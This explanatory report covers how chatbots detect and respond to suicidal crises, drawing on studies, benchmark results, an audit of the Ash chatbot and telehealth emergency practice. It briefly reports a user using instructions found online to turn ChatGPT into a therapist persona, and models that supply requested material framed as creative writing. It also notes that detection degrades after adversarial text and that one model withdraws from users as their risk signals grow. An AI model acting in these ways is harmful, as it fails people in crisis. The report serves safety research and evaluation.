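# Chatbots and suicidal crises: what an AI cannot see or do, and how human oversight can fill the gap

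## Suicidal crises, the people who respond and the chatbots people now tell

Suicide prevention means noticing that a person may be close to ending their life, keeping them safe during the crisis and getting them lasting care. Relatives, friends, doctors, therapists and crisis line counsellors all do part of this work. In recent years, many people in crisis have also written to chatbots. A chatbot answers at any hour, but there is usually no person involved who could ring a relative or go to the person's home.

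Suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). Saltz and Leibowicz add that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. In the United States and Canada, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 for free at any hour. Many other countries have their own crisis lines.

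### How suicidal risk rises and falls

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead but does not think about causing their own death, and active when the person thinks about killing themselves. Some people go on to form a plan or an intent to act, make preparations, or attempt suicide. In an acute crisis, a person may act on suicidal thoughts within minutes, hours or days.

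People do not always move through these stages in order. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that a person can move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within a single conversation. Someone who begins an evening's chat with a vague wish not to wake up may be close to acting an hour later, and calmer again an hour after that. A judgement of risk goes out of date quickly. Self-harm without any wish to die, which some people use to relieve acute emotional pain, is a distinct behaviour, but it is associated with a higher risk of suicide later.

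Clinicians often order the stages with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS. Three American universities (Columbia, Pennsylvania and Pittsburgh) developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for clinical trials, according to the Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. Its first part rates the severity of ideation on five levels, which the systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* lists as follows:

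1. a wish to be dead
2. active suicidal thoughts of a general kind
3. suicidal thoughts that include a method
4. suicidal intent
5. suicidal intent with a plan

The scale ranks suicidal thoughts about a possible method below an intention to act, and the top level requires both intent and a plan. The other parts cover how intense the thoughts are (how often they come, how long they last, whether the person can control them and what holds the person back), what the person has already done, and how dangerous any past attempt was. The part on behaviour distinguishes an attempt that someone else interrupted from one that the person broke off.

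The short version, or screener, takes a few minutes at most, and the asker needs no mental health training. The form from the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene (2008) begins with two questions, one about a wish to be dead and one about thoughts of killing oneself. People who answer yes to the second are asked three more, about method, intent and plan, before the last question, about behaviour, which everyone is asked. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a review of studies in children's emergency care, gives this last question as whether the person has done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life, and if so whether this was in the past three months. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for how to respond to the answers. Most of the studies in the review counted any recent ideation as a positive result, but one excluded passive ideation.

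*The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), an early test of the scale's validity, reports that adolescents whose worst-ever ideation included intent, with or without a plan, had four times the risk of a later attempt associated with current ideation alone. The worst point in someone's past can thus matter more than what they feel today, and a listener meeting them for the first time may not know about it. The review of emergency care tools describes the evidence on the scale's measurement quality as mixed. A more basic limit is that a high rating, though a reason to act, is a poor forecast for the individual. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

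### What a trained person does

A trained person usually begins by asking directly about suicide. The Columbia Lighthouse Project holds that plain language gets the most honest answers, and its screener uses the words "killing yourself." The responder then assesses what the person intends, whether they have a plan and could carry it out, what they have done before, and who is with them. A skilled clinician accepts that the pain is real but disputes the conclusion the person draws from it, for instance by asking what evidence there is that they are a burden to others.

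Unless the danger is so immediate that everything else must wait, the two of them write a safety plan together. This short document lists the person's own warning signs, things that have helped them cope, people whose company steadies them and whom to contact in an emergency. It also covers means safety, which means putting distance between the person and whatever they might use to harm themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

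The trained person also stays in contact while the danger lasts and connects the person in crisis to care. They rarely call emergency responders, and only when an attempt seems imminent and nothing else will keep the person safe. Many people fear such a call, and some avoid helplines or hide their thoughts because they expect to be hospitalized against their will. Members of some minority groups have particular reason to fear a visit from the police.

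Much of this work falls to crisis lines, which people in distress can phone, text or message. Trained counsellors answer, ask about suicide, try to calm the situation and help the person find further care. The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which opened in 2022, is the main one in the United States.

QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer) is a simpler routine for people who are not professionals. Its supporters liken it to CPR, which bystanders can also learn. Members of the public train as "gatekeepers", who ask whether a person is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuade them to accept help, and direct them to it. Crisis lines also use the framework. One participant in the consultations for the Partnership on AI primer asked whether a chatbot could be a gatekeeper. The idea has some appeal, since questioning and persuading can happen in a text conversation. But a human gatekeeper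 can also walk the person to a clinic or sit beside them while they call for help.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case that shows this difference. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. She had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, but had written about it to ChatGPT for months. The chatbot praised her courage in speaking up and gave her a list of suggestions that included a therapist, a safety plan and 988. NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts. Whiteside said she would have started with the suicidal thoughts, asking what they had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Rottenberg's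 mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided more in the people around her, and might be alive. A single case cannot settle that, but this one shows how much a person can tell a chatbot while hiding it from the people who could have come to help her.

### Six steps, and one night

Discussions of chatbots and suicide often use the word "escalation" for several different things. An invented case helps to distinguish them. Dana, who is 34 and lives alone, writes to a chatbot at one in the morning about losing her job. She adds that her family would be better off without her and, some messages later, that she may not be safe tonight.

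| Step | What it means | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk detection | Noticing that a message or conversation may signal danger | The system flags her remark about her family |
| Risk assessment | Judging how serious and how near the danger is, from history, intent, plan, means and circumstances | A counsellor, or the chatbot, asks whether she is thinking of suicide, whether she intends to act and whether this has happened before |
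| Referral | Telling the user about outside help, which the user must then contact | The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line |
| Notification | Telling a third person, such as a parent or friend, that the user may be in danger | Her sister receives a message that asks her to check on Dana |
| Warm handoff | Connecting the user directly to a human who takes over, with no gap in contact | A crisis counsellor joins the chat and carries on from there |
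| Active rescue | Sending emergency responders to a person, sometimes without that person's consent | An ambulance or a police car goes to her flat |

Detecting a warning sign doesn't establish how much danger a person is in. Dana's remark about her family might be bitterness after a quarrel, and the only way to find out is to ask more questions. The signs may also be spread across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains faint signs of danger and a later one contains a request that looks harmless on its own.

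The remaining steps differ in who knows about the danger and who has to act next. If the chatbot refers Dana to a crisis line, only Dana knows, and nothing more happens if she puts the phone down. If it notifies her sister, a second person knows, but the sister may be asleep and has probably had no training. After a warm handoff, a trained human is talking to Dana but may be hundreds of miles away. Active rescue brings someone to her door if somebody has her address. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety which found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals. That research concerned handoffs between human providers, so it only indirectly supports handoffs from a chatbot. It also assumes that the person accepts the new contact. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) lists as an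 open problem users who would rather keep talking to the AI than be passed to a human.

An escalation pathway is a fixed series of steps that brings a detected risk to a human who can act on it. A service may detect risk well but have no such pathway. In early 2026, most of the leading AI companies offered crisis resources, and some sent certain conversations to human reviewers, but Saltz and Leibowicz knew of none that connected a user at risk of suicide or self-harm with direct human support or law enforcement.

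OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added an optional feature called Trusted Contact in May 2026. It lets a user name someone who has agreed to be notified in a crisis. According to NPR, a small team of trained people first reviews the situation, and if they see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that includes none of the chat. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, called this a small step in the right direction, since a user can get around it by writing from another account. She would like a warm handoff, in which a trained human could join the conversation.

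### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are offered for writing, study, programming and much else. People also use them for mental health support, though they were not built as a mental health service. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a character to talk to, and many users form a lasting attachment to it. Purpose-built chatbots, such as Wysa, are designed and offered for mental health support. Because of these differences, the makers of each kind have different obligations to users. The likelihood of human supervision, a standing arrangement in which trained people watch, review or can take over what an AI service does, also differs.

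People can easily use one kind of chatbot as another. Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, then used instructions she had found on Reddit to turn it into a therapist called Harry. The same model can also run in all three kinds of product, because AI companies sell other developers access to their models. Saltz and Leibowicz focus on general-purpose chatbots because far more people use them, including people in crisis who have never looked for a mental health app.

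### How many people tell a chatbot

Using chatbots for everyday distress is common and growing. In the survey behind RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Most of them had told nobody about it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure both use and disclosure. However, feeling stressed is very different from being in a suicidal crisis, so these figures are a poor measure of how many users are in danger.

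The best-known figure on that comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. The company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. NPR applied the 0.15% to ChatGPT's stated 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. By the end of August 2026 the service had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If the share has not changed, about 1.5 million people now have such conversations each week.

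The 0.15% figure may well have changed. OpenAI called it an initial analysis and warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed. The figure also covers a single week, and multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total because some of the same people come back week after week. It covers only one company's product and leaves out companion apps and purpose-built services.

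OpenAI's figures can include false alarms and miss real cases. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Some of the 1.5 million may be in no danger. But the 0.15% includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, which correspond roughly to the upper levels of the Columbia scale. A user who writes only of wishing not to wake up would probably not be counted, nor would Dana in the first part of her conversation, when she had mentioned only her job and her family.

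## Recognising danger from what a user writes

A chatbot can notice Dana's remark about her family from the text alone, but to judge how much danger she is in, it has to ask her questions and get honest answers. Current systems are much better at noticing such remarks than at judging the danger.

The conversational model may detect signs of danger itself and change its reply, or a separate program, called a classifier, may read the user's messages and sort them into "risk" and "no risk". Researchers usually test the conversational model with simulated users, often played by another language model. Clinicians or a separate language model then grade the replies.

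Four tests from 2026 supply much of the evidence. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest in August. The Seattle company mpathic announced a clinician-built benchmark in *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026). Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed its role plays on suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared an automated benchmark, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), with the judgement of human clinicians. In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested five models on single messages from public mental health datasets.

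| Test | Material | Models | Who graded the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Over 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users | 77 variants from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026 | Automated judges, using criteria developed with over 30 clinical experts |
| mpathic | 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns on suicide | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Clinicians |
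| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns | GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3 Pro preview | Six clinicians, three per conversation, and four language models |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | 2,046 single messages | gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-nano, Llama-4-Scout, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | gpt-4o-mini, after a check against two human experts |

### Noticing and asking

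The VERA-MH scoring guide has five scales, including one for detecting possible risk and another for confirming it. To confirm risk, the chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. The clinicians gave 270 ratings on each scale. In 4 of them (1.5%), they judged that the chatbot had missed a sign of risk, and in 144 (53.3%), that it had failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment.

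These figures probably understate the gap. Some of the 270 ratings are for conversations with no apparent risk, where the chatbot had nothing to confirm, so the failure rate must be higher where a question was needed. The standard is also low, since a single question meets it. The Columbia screener has up to six, and a counsellor would go on to ask who is with the person and what happened that day.

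The study used only 90 conversations, built from ten invented users, and the clinicians found the way those users wrote only "somewhat realistic". All the authors and raters work for Spring Health, a mental health company. The main aim was to check the benchmark, and those results were good but imperfect. Agreement among the clinicians reached 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm. The language models used as judges identified between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category, so automated grading alone can miss some serious failures.

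The models in mpathic's benchmark often recognised distress, but GeekWire reports that their replies regularly failed to meet a clinician's standard for handling a real crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users to help.

It is also hard to judge how serious a danger is, especially in the middle of the range. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2025 test in which clinicians had sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered every question at the lowest level directly. At the highest level, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 answered almost none directly, and GPT-5.1 answered 14%, nearly all because of one question. The models differed more at the level just below, where GPT-5 gave direct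 answers in 34% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 56%. However, the test concerns the risk in a question, and a person in great danger can ask a harmless one.

### Plain statements and indirect signs

Chatbots have become much better at responding to users who state their danger openly. Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they steered users towards human support more often than earlier models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Companies had already withdrawn the older models from their consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through developer interfaces, where safeguards may have differed. For current models, it compared the consumer apps with the developer interfaces and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with crisis resources.

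In mpathic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide risk, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the company, told Axios that many systems do fairly well when the risk is very explicit, but that almost all struggled with subtler signals. The company's announcement ranks models without giving error rates, and its clients include AI developers whose models it may test.

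An indirect sign can be a vague remark, like Dana's, or a request. In the messages that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues collected, some people asked for information related to self-harm or suicide without saying why. All five models handled such messages worse than open disclosures and tended to answer them as neutral factual questions. Yet when the researchers asked language models to classify the same kind of message, the models could often label it as a sign of crisis. This is probably because a classification task asks the model to look for danger, while in an ordinary chat the model tries to answer the user's request. A company therefore cannot assume that a chatbot will respond well to these messages because it classifies them well.

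Overall rates of harmful replies were low, from 0.26% for gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast, but about 60% of the messages showed no crisis, which lowers these averages. For messages with suicidal ideation, the rate was 0.35% for gpt-5-nano and 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4 Fast's rate was 17.5% for messages about self-harm. Most of the models tested were small or fast ones, not their makers' strongest, and gpt-4o-mini graded all the replies, including its own.

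Transluce found a related weakness in models up to July 2026. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, a user might ask for help with a piece of creative writing whose details suggested it was about their own suicide. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the requested material. A test that checked only for a crisis line number would count such replies as successes.

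A novelist and a person in crisis may send the same sentence, so no system can resolve the ambiguity just by reading more carefully. A chatbot that treats every such message as an emergency will frustrate the novelist, but if it assumes the message is fiction, it may fail the person in crisis. A human reader faces the same difficulty and would normally ask the sender what they meant.

### What happens in long conversations

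Many of these tests use short conversations. The role plays from mpathic last at most 15 turns, and the VERA-MH conversations at most 20. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a *Nature Medicine* audit of nine chatbots that allowed no more than ten turns. Sophie Rottenberg, by contrast, wrote to ChatGPT for months. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations, which are most likely among users who keep returning to the same chat.

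In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) took 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, and inserted them at different depths, up to 200 turns, in transcripts of real psychotherapy and in synthetic conversations. They asked 49 language models and 8 clinicians to decide whether each statement contained suicidal ideation. They scored the answers with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls when a reader misses real cases or raises false alarms.

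Scores fell in every model family as conversations grew longer. Larger and newer models did better but also declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns, though eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than they did at 200 turns. Short tests therefore overstate how well a model will do later in a conversation.

The researchers tested twelve of the best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns and found that the loss depended on the content of the earlier conversation, not just its length. Performance fell most after text designed to undermine the model's instructions. Repeating the instructions restored a median of 89% of the lost performance in therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the adversarial conversations. Developers can easily add such reminders. But the models in this experiment were explicitly told to look for suicidal ideation,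 and a chatbot helping someone with homework has no such instruction unless its developer has supplied one.

A chatbot may also detect danger but respond by discouraging further conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further talk as a user sent more signals of risk. They think other models may do the same but showed it only for this one. Clinical practice calls for encouraging the person to keep talking as risk rises, since a person who feels dismissed has less reason to answer the next question.

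There is some evidence that chatbots don't have to become less cautious as a conversation gets longer. 404 Media reported on tests with simulated users who showed signs of delusion. The models that scored higher on safety grew more cautious as the chats went on. The newest GPT model and Claude did best, while Grok and Gemini did worst. This result doesn't carry over directly to suicidal crises, because delusions and suicidal thoughts call for different responses.

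### The Ash system and its audit

Simulated users write what researchers imagine people in crisis would write. Stamatis and colleagues instead examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's purpose-built chatbot. Ash has two safeguards that work in parallel.

The main model is the conversational one, which Slingshot AI trained on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed and then refined with expert annotations. It is supposed to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-harm during the conversation and, when the risk is high enough, give the user crisis resources such as 988.

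An independent classifier reads the user's messages but has no access to what the conversational model writes or computes. A fast program first flags anything that might be relevant, which produces many false alarms, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If the language model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and puts Ash under closer safety monitoring for up to five turns. The banner can appear even when the conversation carries on normally, for example after a user mentions an attempt from years ago but no present danger.

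The classifier and the conversational model can make up for each other's failures. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the danger, but the conversational model linked the symbols to the earlier explanation and gave crisis resources.

For the audit, the researchers drew 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A separate language model, the judge, checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not.

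| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| The judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| The classifier had caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians reviewed the rest | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians found no risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Clinicians found risk, and Ash had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Clinicians found risk, and Ash had given none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

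All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting a person but gave no number. The reported false negative rate of 0.38% is these three failures divided by the 800 flagged conversations. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the data reassuring.

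The reported false negative rate is too low because its denominator is wrong. A false negative rate normally means the share of real cases that a system misses, but the 800 conversations include 264 in which the clinicians found no risk. Excluding these leaves at most 536 real cases and raises the rate to at least 0.56%, which is still very low. On the same count, the classifier alone missed 80 of 536, or about 15%, which is a good reason not to rely on a classifier alone.

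A more serious weakness is that no clinician read the 19,200 conversations that the judge left unflagged. If only one in a thousand of them contained a risk that both safeguards had also missed, that would add 19 failures to the 3 and raise the rate to about 4%. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is a lower bound. The judge and the safeguards may also share blind spots, because they all use language technology to look for danger in the same text. The clean record for December is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sent clinicians only the conversations that the judge had flagged in at least three of its four passes. For September one flag had been enough, so the December review was more likely to miss the less obvious cases.

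The sample may also be skewed, because people who are keeping a secret seem more likely to refuse to let a company study their conversations. Four of the six authors, including the first, work for Slingshot AI.

The audit also set a modest standard for success, passing any conversation in which the user received a crisis resource. It did not consider whether Ash asked good questions, whether the user called or whether the user was safe the next day. The researchers also did not measure how often the system raised false alarms, and the benchmark results give some reason to wonder about that. Ash gave harmful replies to only 0.4% of a set of prompts on suicide and self-harm, against 12% to 44% for three GPT-5 models, though its rate rose to 10% when the testers pressed once more. But some of its safety comes from avoiding the subject, since it directly answered just 5% of the questions that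 clinicians had placed at the lowest level of risk, most of them requests for public statistics.

### Why most alarms are false

False alarms matter because few users are in danger. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users in a week and 0.15% of them, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, write something that shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people. Suppose also that a detector flags 95% of those people (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Both detector figures are invented, and both are generous.

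| | Users at risk | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| No flag | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector correctly flags 1,425 people and wrongly flags 9,985, so about one flag in eight is correct. It wrongly flags only 1% of the people who are not at risk, but they outnumber the people at risk by about 666 to one. A service that wanted a human to review every flag would need enough staff to review all 11,410.

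Better specificity increases the share of correct flags far more than better sensitivity does. A detector that missed nobody would add 75 correct flags but still produce the 9,985 wrong ones. At 99.9% specificity, the wrong flags fall to about 1,000 and nearly six flags in ten are right. This is why a slow second check like Ash's is useful, as it can remove false alarms without having to read everything.

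The result also depends on who uses the service. In the Ash audit, up to 536 of 20,000 conversations, or 2.7%, contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the same share of a million users were at risk, about seven in ten of the imaginary detector's alarms would be correct. The same detector can therefore work tolerably in a mental health app but produce mostly false alarms in a general-purpose chatbot.

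The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. An unnecessary banner with a phone number is a small nuisance. A message to a user's sister may reveal something the user wanted to keep private, and a police visit may frighten or harm a person who was never in danger. A flag that is right one time in eight may well justify asking the user a question, but it is weak grounds for sending anyone to their home.

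### Why a correct flag is still not a prediction

Even the 1,425 correct flags in the example only identify people who have expressed suicidal plans or intent. Robert Litman estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over a couple of years, but a chatbot would need to know about the next few hours.

Research on human prediction gives little reason to expect that better reading of users' messages will close this gap. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) reviewed fifty years of studies and found that the known risk factors predict suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. Depression, earlier self-harm and the other familiar factors do raise risk, but they are common and suicide is rare, so the calculation above applies to clinicians as much as to software.

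People may also conceal suicidal intent. Insel notes that roughly half of people who die by suicide were receiving mental health treatment, and that most of those who die deny any suicidal intent when a clinician asks. He also describes suicide as often impulsive, so someone who truthfully denies intent may become suicidal within hours. Some researchers have looked for signs that do not depend on self-report, such as where people's attention is drawn in psychological tests, but a chatbot that works from ordinary messages has no access to these.

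Some people tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else, which might give it a better view of present danger than a therapist gets in a weekly appointment. It is not known whether this helps predict who will later harm themselves. The simulated users had no later outcomes to measure, and Stamatis and colleagues did not follow Ash's users over time.

If nobody can reliably tell which few users will attempt suicide, a service that ranks users by risk and helps only those at the top will miss many of the people it is meant to protect. It makes more sense to treat every flag as a reason to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts and to offer support. Clinicians similarly write a safety plan with a suicidal person without first having to know whether that person would have made an attempt.

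## Why a chatbot cannot check a user's surroundings

A chatbot could help Dana write a safety plan in which she agrees to move a possible means of self-harm out of reach. If she then types that she has done so, the chatbot receives only that sentence. She may have moved it, she may have meant to but not done it, or she may just want the questions to stop.

The argument that a chatbot cannot judge a user's immediate safety has four steps:

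1. Immediate safety depends partly on facts outside the conversation: where the person is, which means are within reach, whether they have been drinking or taking drugs, whether they are injured and who is with them.
2. A chatbot normally has only what the user types.
3. A typed answer can be false, incomplete or out of date, and the chatbot has nothing to check it against.
4. A chatbot can therefore find out what the user reports, but it cannot establish whether the user is safe.

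A user's surroundings and physical condition matter in a suicidal crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz count social isolation and access to means among the risk factors for suicide, and an injury is a medical emergency whatever the person now intends. But the danger also depends on intent, which even a doctor in the same room cannot see. Someone who has the means at hand but no wish to die is in much less danger.

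The second premise has exceptions. Many services can estimate a user's country or city from the network connection, and some store earlier conversations. But they rarely have the user's medical history, and most AI systems have no access to a user's history of suicide attempts and self-harm, which Saltz and Leibowicz call the most reliable indicators of future risk.

A chatbot can at least compare a user's answers with each other. If a user writes that she lives alone and later that her flatmate is asleep next door, it can ask about the difference. But users can lie consistently or make honest mistakes, such as misjudging how drunk they are. An answer that was true can also become false within minutes.

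A chatbot cannot check a user's surroundings, but this is a narrower claim than the common one that it "cannot assess" a person at risk. It still has reason to ask questions, because many people answer truthfully and their answers are often the only information anyone has.

### A counsellor cannot see the room either

Crisis lines have the same limitation. The 988 Lifeline tells users that they need not say who or where they are, and that most of what its counsellors record is what people choose to share. In a text chat, a counsellor reads the same kind of messages as a chatbot and so has the same evidence about the user's surroundings.

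A telephone call adds some clues. Wärdig and Hultsjö (2026), in *Creating a Safety Net*, interviewed 22 nursing staff in Swedish psychiatric care who assess suicide risk by phone. The staff described picturing where the patient was, what the patient was doing and whether anyone else was there. They also listened closely to tone of voice. A calm voice worried them because it could mean the person had decided to die, while people who used strong words did not always intend to die. Staff could also look up the patient's medical records, and some had known their patients for a long time.

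Even so, many of the staff did not think the telephone was enough. A patient could say one thing while preparing to do another. Drug or alcohol problems and psychosis made calls particularly hard to judge. Some staff said they might have judged patients differently in person, and had sent patients to a psychiatric emergency department when a face-to-face meeting might have made this unnecessary. Several wanted more video calls. Wärdig and Hultsjö recorded how experienced staff believe they work, but did not test whether a calm voice signals danger.

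Suppose Dana types that her sister has arrived. Neither a chatbot nor a text counsellor can tell whether this is true, and a message signed by the sister would prove little more. If Dana were on the phone, a counsellor could ask to speak to her sister.

| Fact | Text | Phone | Live video | Same room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The user's answer, sometimes a rough area from the network | The same, plus background sounds | The same, plus whatever is in view | The helper is there |
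| Means within reach | The user's answer | The user's answer | Whatever the camera shows | The helper can look and move things |
| Intoxication | The user's answer, perhaps confused typing | Slurred or slowed speech | Speech and appearance | Speech, appearance and smell |
| Injury | The user's answer | The user's answer, perhaps laboured breathing | Injuries in view | The helper can examine the person |
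| Who else is there | The user's answer | Other voices | People in view | The helper can see |
| Whether the user took an agreed step | The user's answer | The user's answer, or a second person's | The user can show it | The helper can watch or do it |

A chatbot and a human counsellor see the same text, but the counsellor can also get someone else to check the user's surroundings. In the Swedish clinics, one member of staff would keep the patient talking while a colleague rang the emergency services.

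### Asking for the address before anything goes wrong

Clinicians who treat patients by phone or video have developed a routine for this problem, which the US Department of Health and Human Services sets out in *Creating an emergency plan for telebehavioral health*. Before the first visit, the clinician should record the numbers of emergency services near the patient and the name of a relative, friend or neighbour who could come to help. The clinician should also confirm the address where the patient is during the visit, which may not be the home address on file.

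A clinician in one city who dials 911 for a patient in another may reach the wrong dispatcher, as the online therapy company Talkspace warns its clinicians in *Navigating Emergency (911) Calls in Telehealth*. The US Veterans Health Administration has its clinicians look up the dispatch number for the patient's area and ask who else is physically present, according to *Practice Considerations for Adapting in-Person Groups to Telerehabilitation*. The dispatch number will probably be a non-emergency line, so the clinician may wait longer for an answer.

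Clinicians ask where a patient is at the start of a telehealth session because people panic in emergencies and may be unable to explain where they are, according to a University of Washington training course, *Crisis Management and Risk Assessment* (2024). The American Psychiatric Association's *Patient Safety and Emergency Management* advises clinicians to get an exact address or, if there is none, a description specific enough for emergency services to find the patient. Central Michigan University's *PRiSMM Telehealth Practices* recommends getting the apartment number too, and identifying people around the patient who can help keep watch. Such a person could confirm that the patient had taken an agreed step.

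None of this verifies anything by itself, since a patient can give a false address, but it means the clinician already has an answer if the patient becomes unable to respond.

The review *Synthesis of the Evidence on What Works for Whom in Telemental Health* lists a patient suddenly leaving a session for no clear reason among the situations that are hard to manage remotely. Federal advice is for clinicians to agree with patients beforehand on what to do if the connection fails, and to notify the emergency contact if the patient seems to be in crisis. A chatbot user who stops typing may have fallen asleep, lost the signal or come to harm. People often leave chatbot conversations without saying goodbye, so silence alone is very weak evidence that something is wrong.

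Chatbot makers could copy much of this. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a 2025 review, records proposals that apps should hold local helpline numbers and let users add a trusted relative's details. Sona, a purpose-built chatbot with clinicians on call, already collects emergency contacts. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a study in which participants gave theirs at enrolment. One participant was uneasy about giving such numbers to a clinician who rang "out of the blue" and would have liked more warning. This supports asking for contacts early and explaining why they are needed.

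The practice of collecting an address and an emergency contact in advance is harder to transfer to a general-purpose chatbot, because people don't expect to give these details before asking for a recipe. The chatbot could wait until a conversation turns dangerous, but by then the user may be less able or less willing to answer. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users name an emergency contact in advance, but it does not provide their address.

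### Routing a 988 call is not the same as locating the caller

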